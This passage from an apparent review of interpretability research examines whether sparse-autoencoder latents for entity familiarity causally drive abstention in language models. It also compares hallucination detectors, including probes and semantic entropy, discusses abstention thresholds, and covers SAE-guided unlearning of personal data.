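For Llama's mean-difference direction, installing the value reproduces most of the natural difference in abstention, but removing it has little effect. For Gemma's, removing the value eliminates more than half of the difference, while installing it reproduces only about a quarter.

Both patterns could arise from a second signal. Suppose a model abstains when either of two signals marks a name as unknown. Installing one signal on a known entity then causes an abstention, but removing one from an unknown entity changes nothing because the other remains, which resembles Llama. If the model instead abstains only when both signals mark the name as unknown, removing either one prevents the abstention and installing just one has no effect, which is closer to Gemma. Real models are unlikely to follow either rule exactly, but the example shows how a model could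 use a feature that has a weak removal score.

In Llama, installing a natural value at the entity token alone raised abstention on known entities by 40 points. An edit at that token can therefore have a large effect without leaving the natural range, at least in this model, so the general design of the test doesn't explain the weak results for the Gemma latents.

The low scores might still depend on how Che and Li wrote the new values into the stream. For the latents, they scaled each edit so that the encoder would output the requested value. Without this scaling, the edit to the unknown-entity latent would have been less than a third as large. If larger edits have larger effects, as in the dose experiment, the scaling probably raised the latent's score.

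### Common names and rare aliases

Che and Li also used their 500 pairs of common names and rare aliases to test whether the known-entity latent affects accuracy, rather than abstention. The latent is higher when the prompt uses the common name instead of the alias, and accuracy is 11.2 points higher, so the researchers copied the latent's value from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt.

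| Copied into the alias prompt | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Known-entity latent's value | −0.2 [−2.0, 1.6] |
| The whole residual-stream vector at that site | +10.6 [7.2, 14.0] |

Copying the whole vector recovered nearly all of the improvement, so the experiment targeted the right layer and token. Copying only the latent's value recovered none of it, and the interval excludes an effect of two points or more.

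However, the whole vector contains whatever facts the model has gathered about the entity, and a signal that a name is familiar can't supply a missing genre or release date. The test is a fair one for the stronger claim that the latent gives the model access to facts it has already stored. If it did, raising the latent under the alias should have helped on at least some questions.

### Controls that give a positive result

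A test that always gave weak results would provide little evidence about these latents, so Che and Li looked for features that pass it. They fitted a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B on prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or to refuse. Setting this direction to its average refusal value at the last token of the prompt raised refusals by 29 points on 100 held-out prompts (interval 18 to 39). This control acts at a different token from the latents, just before the model starts its reply, where a direction may affect the output more easily.

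The agreement row in the table of scores is the grammatical control. A model should give a higher probability to "is" than "are" after "The nurse", and the reverse after "The nurses". Other researchers had already identified SAE latents connected with this choice in Pythia 70M, a very small open model. Che and Li treated 147 of them, spread over six layers, as one feature and tested it on nouns that weren't used in the selection. Installation, removal and rescue all scored about 0.9 or higher. Random sets with the same number of latents and similar firing rates changed the preference between the verbs by only 0.28 to 0.65 units, compared with a natural difference of 7.3.

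This shows that SAE latents can pass the tests, but the comparison favors the agreement latents. There are 147 of them in six places, while each entity latent is a single entry at one layer. The model also produces the verb immediately, whereas abstention is a property of a whole reply.

The agreement latents also show that an edit's accuracy inside the SAE can be a misleading guide to its effect on the model. A second way of writing the values matched the encoder's readings far more closely, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. The model's later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's readings, so two edits with nearly the same readings can have different effects.

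### The angle between detecting and refusing

Galeone and colleagues found that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B perfectly separates their invented entities from real ones, yet makes up answers about roughly 70% of the invented ones. They suggested that the direction that detects an invented entity is barely aligned with the direction that produces a refusal.

Both directions in the main comparison come from the model's output matrix, which has a vector for each word in the vocabulary. Adding a word's vector to the last layers makes that word more likely. The detection direction is the average vector of cautious opening words minus that of confident ones. The refusal direction is calculated the same way from refusing and complying words.

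| Direction | Words it promotes | Words it opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The cosine similarity between the two was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.12 to 0.20 across four chat models from three families, compared with roughly 0.02 expected by chance. Galeone and colleagues describe this as a small but reproducible alignment.

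The word lists themselves may explain it. "I" is on the promoted side of both and "The" is on the opposed side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If every word's vector had the same length and different words were at right angles, these overlaps alone would give

$$
\cos = \frac{\tfrac{1}{20}(1+1-1)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}}} \approx 0.11
$$

Real word vectors are less regular than that, but the calculation comes close to the value measured in Gemma. It could also explain simply why four models with different tokenizers gave similar numbers, since each test used the same word lists.

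The cosine was 0.1197 in the base version of Gemma 2 2B and 0.1200 in the chat version. Both numbers depend only on the output matrix, so chat training left these rows almost unchanged. The activations did change. In the base model, real entities lay 23.2 units further towards the cautious words than invented ones. After chat training, invented entities lay 49.8 units further towards them than real ones. Chat training therefore seems to have connected invented names with cautious openings, even though the cosine barely changed.

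The interventions are more informative than the angle. Adding the direction computed from the activations made Gemma refuse less often. Multiplying the activation of the SAE latent that fired on 88% of the invented entities by up to 50 didn't change refusals, but that latent is at layer 22 of 26, so few later layers could respond to it. Adding the hand-picked detection direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. However, this edit directly raises the scores of words like "Unfortunately", so the reduction is weak evidence about how the model uses familiarity.

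A small cosine doesn't rule out an influence either, because later layers can turn one signal into another that has a different direction. Steering along Gemma 4 12B's familiarity direction controlled its refusals, despite a cosine of only −0.14 with the refusal direction. Brzezinka cautions that this steering doesn't show that the model's natural familiarity signal affects its refusals. Showing this would require edits confined to the prompt, on new entities, or a test like rescue.

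The angle also depends on whether the model refuses. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched questions for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. Each set had one question about something invented or otherwise unknowable, one asking for something unsafe, and a harmless, answerable counterpart to each. Across six models, the shift in activations from answerable to unknowable questions and the shift from safe to unsafe ones, both measured at the end of the prompt, had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were most alike.

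This is far above the values from Galeone and colleagues, but Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models refused both problem questions and answered both counterparts. The directions from Son and colleagues therefore reflect the difference between refusing and answering as much as the difference between unknown and known. Gemma mostly answers Galeone and colleagues' questions about invented entities, so their activation-based direction reflects refusal much less, and its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06.

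### Ablating 200 latents

A group of latents might have more influence than a single one. Steering with one latent did not improve the match between Qwen3.6-27B's refusals and its knowledge. Vicentino then removed the top 200 latents, about 0.3% of the dictionary. Removing them had an effect four to eight standard deviations larger than removing random sets of the same size.

By that measure alone, the group seemed to control when the model answered. Vicentino then used another language model to check whether the answers about known entities were correct.

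| Answers about known entities | Before | After removing 200 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 62% | 77% |
| Right | 8% | 0% |
| Neither (the remainder) | 30% | 23% |

Removing the 200 latents made the model invent more answers and eliminated the few correct ones. It did not make the model better at deciding when to answer. Some of these latents may help the model recall facts, so removing them could damage both recall and caution. The low starting accuracy is also odd, because a model should correctly answer more than 8% of questions about entities it knows. Either the questions were much harder than those used to label the entities as known, or the standard for that label was loose.

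Random sets are also a weak comparison if their latents are mostly inactive on the tested names, since removing an inactive latent changes nothing. Matching the firing rates, as Che and Li did for the agreement latents, guards against this.

### How strong the negative evidence is

One defense of the published latents against these results is that later layers may compensate. Earlier studies of other models found that when researchers disable some attention heads or layers, later components partly make up for the loss. Che and Li accept that this could hide some of the effect of removal and rescue. Compensation is a less natural explanation for weak installation, but a related problem may be that when the researchers install an "unknown" value on a well-known player, everything the model has recalled about that player is still in the stream and may outweigh it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*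 (2026) describes a similar case, in which the signal to abstain arrives too late to overturn a commitment to answer that has already built up.

The dose experiment largely avoids that problem because it raised the latent on questions about unknown entities, where the model has few facts that could counteract the signal. Raising the latent to its natural value still added only 1.5 points.

A second defense is that the edits to the latents changed only one layer and one token. For comparison, removing the refusal direction at a single layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. If the unknown-entity signal also reaches the tokens after the name, removing it only at the name will leave it in those later tokens. The weight edit by Ferrando and colleagues did apply at every layer and token, but it removed far more than the latent's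 own activity. Nobody has yet removed only that activity at every layer and token.

The intervals are also wide. With 148 pairs, the unknown-entity latent's installation score could be as high as 0.34, which would be a substantial share for one latent among thousands. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 700 pairs. The pairs may not be typical of the dataset either, because the model abstained on 58% of their unknown entities, compared with 33% and 37% in the two larger samples. The dose experiment and the alias test have narrower intervals, and both showed almost no effect.

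The most plausible defense is that each latent captures only part of a wider representation. The unknown-entity latent is inactive on many unknown names, and installing the value of an inactive latent changes very little. Its value differed by only 4.6 units on average between the two members of a pair, slightly less than one standard deviation. In the same pairs, removing the mean-difference direction had a larger effect than removing either latent, and its interval lies entirely above both of theirs. Gemma's abstentions therefore depend on something about familiarity at the entity token, and one SAE latent captures only a small part of it. The intervals for installation overlap, so that test doesn't show whether the direction has a larger effect than the latents.

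If this defense is right, the chat model may still use a familiarity signal, but neither published latent is that signal. A fair test of this broader claim would treat a set of familiarity latents as one feature, as with the agreement latents, and set them to values they naturally take at several layers and at every token from the name to the end of the prompt.

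## What the signal says about the truth of an answer

A chat model that relied fully on a familiarity signal could still give wrong answers, because the signal concerns the name in a question and not the requested fact. For example, most models can correctly complete "Robert Lewandowski's sport is", because he is one of Poland's most famous footballers, but few are likely to correctly complete "Robert Lewandowski's first schoolteacher was". Because the name comes first, the vector at its last token is identical in both prompts, and so is the activation of every latent there. The known-entity latent can therefore correctly mark the name as familiar while the model makes up a teacher.

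### Familiar names and wrong answers

Brzezinka measured both familiarity and correctness in the four Bielik models for the same 42 famous Polish athletes, with five answers per athlete. The lenient grader accepted answers that had the right identity and sport and no invented major achievements, even if they were incomplete or cut off.

| Model | Probe AUROC, famous against invented | All five answers right, strict | All five right, lenient | At least three right, lenient |
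|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 | 19 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 | 16 | 36 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.990 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.997 | 19 | 33 | 41 |

The smallest model separates famous from invented names almost perfectly, but it didn't answer all five questions fully correctly for any athlete. Small models often identified the athlete and then added something false, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. The familiarity signal may also improve with model size, but this test is too easy to show it because the AUROC is already near its maximum. Still, a model clearly needs much less capability to recognize a famous name than to describe the person accurately.

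Over a wider range of fame, familiarity and correctness rise together. In Brzezinka's later dataset, 6% of Bielik 11B's answers were correct for the least viewed tenth of entities, compared with 68% for the most viewed tenth. The familiarity score helped predict errors even after controlling for page views and entity type. A low score is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer, but a high score is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because about a third of the answers about the most viewed entities were wrong.

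Predicting which of the famous athletes a model would get wrong was much harder. Brzezinka could make eight comparisons with at least eight athletes in each class. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, and in three of the eight comparisons a probe fitted to shuffled labels did at least as well. The best result, from the 11B model, depends on only nine athletes about whom the model gave at least one wrong answer.

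One reason is that all these names are familiar, so the signal varies little among them. Another is that a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The 4.5B model gave three or four correct answers out of five for 20 of the 42 athletes. The five answers for each athlete start from the same prompt and activations, so a probe at the end of the prompt can at best predict how often the model will be wrong. It can't predict which of the five answers will be wrong.

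### Errors that resemble recall

Some wrong answers also come from much the same process as correct ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in text. That association can lead a model to say that he was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu. The error comes from something the model learned about Obama that doesn't answer the question.

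To find such errors, they asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions based on Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. They then tested how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs for Llama.

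| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the name's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Some of this gap follows from the definitions, which required associated errors to depend on the name about as much as correct answers did. But the same gap appears in page views, which the definitions did not use.

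From the least popular subjects to the most popular, associated errors rose from 1% to 14% of answers, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%. Even for the most popular subjects, more than two-thirds of the errors were unassociated, the kind that detectors can find.

Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering those it had answered correctly. On new questions, the trained model declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly before. The last two rates are nearly equal, so the trained model treated associated errors much like correct answers.

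### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer when asked again. Semantic entropy measures this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and calculating

$$
H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c
$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If five answers agree, $H$ is 0. If three agree and the other two each say something different, it is 0.95, and if all five differ, it is 1.61.

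In the first Bielik study, semantic entropy separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78–0.87 in the three larger models. This test covered all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, so it was easier than the test on famous athletes alone. Brzezinka's later comparison is fairer because it tested semantic entropy and the familiarity probe on the same real entities. Semantic entropy scored 0.76–0.81 in all four models. The probe scored 0.76 in Bielik 11B, 0.72 in PLLuM 12B and 0.91 in Qwen3-14B, although Qwen3 was mostly correct on only 7 of 240 entities. In Gemma 4 12B the probe scored 0.41, mainly because the grader counted most abstentions as correct. Semantic entropy was more consistent across models, but the differences between the best methods on each model were within the margin of error.

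Sampling can detect an answer that changes between samples, but not a false answer that the model repeats every time. Average semantic entropy for famous athletes fell from 0.91 in the smallest Bielik model to 0.26 in the largest, but some of the largest model's consistent answers still contained invented details. Cheang and colleagues likewise report that consistency checks are poor at detecting associated errors.

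### Latents for uncertainty

Ferrando and colleagues searched for a different signal that would predict wrong answers when a chat model doesn't abstain. They looked for it after the question, at the word "model" in the template that introduces the reply. Information from the whole question is available at this position, unlike at the entity token in the Lewandowski prompts, so a latent there could respond differently to a question about his sport than to one about his teacher.

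They removed all abstentions and compared latent activations before correct and wrong answers. They ranked each latent by its lowest t-statistic across the entity types. They used the t-statistic because it reflects how strongly a latent fires, and the model may be uncertain to varying degrees even when it recalls the fact correctly.

The main result comes from the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, for which an SAE was available at layer 13 of 18. The researchers excluded basketball players because the model declined almost every question about them. On test questions, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.732. With a cut-off chosen on the validation set, its F1 score was 0.72, which is modest because a detector that flags every answer would score about 0.67 if half the answers were wrong. The researchers found similar latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

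On ordinary web text, the Gemma 2B latent activates on statements about missing information, such as reports that a fire's cause is still under investigation or that police did not disclose a patient's condition. Here the information is missing from the report or nobody has it yet, which differs from a model lacking a fact that others know. The chat model may represent these two situations similarly, or the latent may respond to something that merely accompanies difficult questions.

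The test also doesn't show that the latent tracks anything beyond familiarity. The questions came from the entities dataset, where correct answers should mostly be about known entities and wrong ones about unknown entities. A latent that tracked only familiarity could therefore predict some of the errors. Repeating the test on known entities alone would show whether the latent also distinguishes facts the model can recall from facts it can't.

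Other latents may correspond to particular kinds of error. *HalluSAE* (2026) links some to wrong numbers and others to replacing one entity with another. Such latents could be useful for questions about famous people, where the name is familiar and only a detail in the answer is wrong.

### Abstaining or searching before answering

A familiarity probe needs only one pass through the prompt, so a system can use it to decide whether to answer. Brzezinka compared this approach with methods that examine the answer after the model writes it. The test used 240 real and 80 invented Polish entities per model, none of which were in the probe's training data.

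The comparison ranks the entities from most to least trusted and asks how many answers would be wrong if the model answered only the first $k$. Averaging over every $k$ gives the area under the risk–coverage curve:

$$
\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e_k}{k}
$$

where $n$ is the number of entities and $e_k$ is the number of wrong answers among the first $k$. Lower is better, and a random ranking gives about the model's overall error rate. Even a perfect ranking doesn't reach zero, because the model eventually runs out of questions it can answer. If it answers a share $r$ correctly, the best possible value is about $1 - r + r\ln r$, which gives the last row of the table.

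| Gate | Bielik 11B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3-14B | PLLuM 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.600 | 0.978 | 0.922 |
| Familiarity probe | 0.701 | 0.712 | 0.923 | 0.852 |
| Semantic entropy, five answers | 0.697 | 0.381 | 0.944 | 0.811 |
| Perfect ranking (calculated) | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

In Bielik 11B, the probe achieves nearly half of the possible improvement and does about as well as semantic entropy, which requires five answers and a second model to group them. In Gemma 4, the probe appears to do worse than no gate, again because it rated answers about unfamiliar names as unreliable, and most of Gemma's abstentions on those names counted as correct. When Gemma did answer, it was wrong 90% of the time, and no gate helped much.

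The gates also leave many errors. An AURC of 0.701 means that, averaged over all cut-offs, about 70% of the answers Bielik gave would be wrong. The probe's output cannot be used directly as the probability that an answer is correct, because the probe estimates whether an entity is real. Its estimates differed from the observed error rates by 41–64 percentage points on average, although refitting them to graded answers reduced this gap to about 6 points or less.

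Abstaining doesn't give the user the missing fact, so Brzezinka suggests using the probe to decide when to search. The comparison measured only selective answering and doesn't show how many errors a search would correct. A system that searches could use a more cautious cut-off than one that abstains, since a false alarm would trigger an unnecessary search rather than withhold a correct answer. But it would still tend to skip the search for famous names, including in cases like Obama's birthplace.

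### Detecting invented entities in long answers

A gate that checks only the question can't catch names and citations that a model invents later in a long answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains probes on the tokens that models generate. Several of the researchers had worked on the original entity latents, but their new probes don't use those latents or any SAE.

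Models wrote detailed answers on many subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then marked the names, dates, citations and other specific details in each answer as supported or not. The probes learned to predict these labels from activations near the end of the network. The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens, since the error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of a year.

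On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version trained together with small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of supported details, this version caught 72% of the unsupported ones. If 10 of an answer's 100 details were unsupported, it would give about seven correct warnings and nine false ones.

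The labels limit how precisely anyone can measure this. A human checker agreed with Claude on 42 of 50 sampled details. When the researchers inserted errors into text based on Wikipedia, Claude found 80.6% of them but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged details as unsupported.

Besides detecting invented names, the probes predicted wrong answers to mathematics problems, with AUROCs of 0.85–0.88. Probes trained on one model's answers worked nearly as well on answers from other models, so they don't depend entirely on the internal state that produced the error. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

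Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many errors wrongly connect real things, as in "Obama was born in Chicago." Their labels count a detail as correct only if it fits the sentence, so the probes can learn to detect some of these errors, though they were not mainly designed for this. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to detect hallucinated entities as a model writes and to grade the model's attempts to correct or retract them.

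### Choosing a threshold

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to make models abstain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token's score exceeded a threshold, the system stopped the answer and replied that it didn't know. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and answered 27.9% of those correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19.1% and answered 50.4% of those correctly.

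The table below converts these percentages into counts for 1,000 questions. A threshold of 1 stops no answers, and a threshold of 0 stops all of them.

| Threshold | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | Correct answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212 | 549 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 96 | 95 | 116 | 454 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 212 | 549 |

At 0.5, the system makes 95 errors by letting wrong answers through and 116 by withholding correct ones. It stops 83% of the wrong answers but also loses 55% of the correct ones. Which threshold is best depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a correct answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs $c$ points, the total value is

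$$
V = \text{correct answers given} - c \times \text{wrong answers given}
$$

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold 1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 102 | 77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −62.5 | 48.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −886 | −94 | 0 |

For a quiz game, where a wrong answer does little harm, leaving the model alone might be best. The threshold of 0.5 is the best of the three when the penalty for a wrong answer is between about 0.26 and 1.01 points. When the penalty is higher, as in most medical uses, it would be better not to use the model for these questions. Other thresholds might do better at some penalties, and anyone choosing one should count both kinds of error on questions like those the system will receive. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of about half the correct answers too great for practical use.

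### Making a model treat a name as unknown

Researchers have also used the recognition latents to try to make a model forget a person, for example after a request to delete personal data. Retraining a large model without their data would cost too much. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) instead change its weights so that the person's name produces activations like those of an unknown name.

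They first select latents at each layer whose firing rates differ by more than 40 percentage points between people on Wikipedia and fictional people. They then give the model only the name of the person to forget and minimize

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\ell} = \sum_{j \in K_{\ell}} \max(z_j + c,\,0) + \sum_{j \in U_{\ell}} \max(c - z_j,\,0)
$$

Here $K_{\ell}$ and $U_{\ell}$ are the known and unknown latents at layer $\ell$, $z_j$ is the raw reading of latent $j$ at the last token of the name, and $c$ is a margin, which they set to 1. The loss reaches zero when every known latent has a reading of −1 or less and every unknown latent has a reading of at least 1. Training all layers at once was unstable, so they trained one randomly chosen layer at a time.

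They tested the method on 100 real people and stopped training before accuracy on other subjects fell by more than 10%.

| Accuracy on questions about | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Gemma 2 9B before | Gemma 2 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person to forget | 81.1% | 46.8% | 80.1% | 57.1% |
| Other subjects | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.7% | 82.2% |

The best competing methods left accuracy about the person at 56.9% in Llama and 71.6% in Gemma. So the latents were a useful training target, but the models could still answer about half of the questions. Llama's accuracy was 37.9% on ordinary questions and 56.3% on prompts designed to get around the unlearning, which suggests it still stored some facts it no longer gave when asked directly.

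Training moved the recognition latents in the intended direction, but this is weak evidence of forgetting because moving them was the explicit goal. In a separate, more informative check on a further-trained version of Llama, the vector at the end of the person's name resembled far fewer words related to that person, especially in the middle and later layers. Yamashita and colleagues interpret this as genuine forgetting. However, the training used only the person's name, so the facts might still be available through a nickname or a description.

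The accuracy score also counts a fact as forgotten whenever the answer lacks it, whether the model abstains or gives a false answer. For someone who has asked a company to delete their data, a model that outputs a false biography of them could be worse than one that still outputs the true one.
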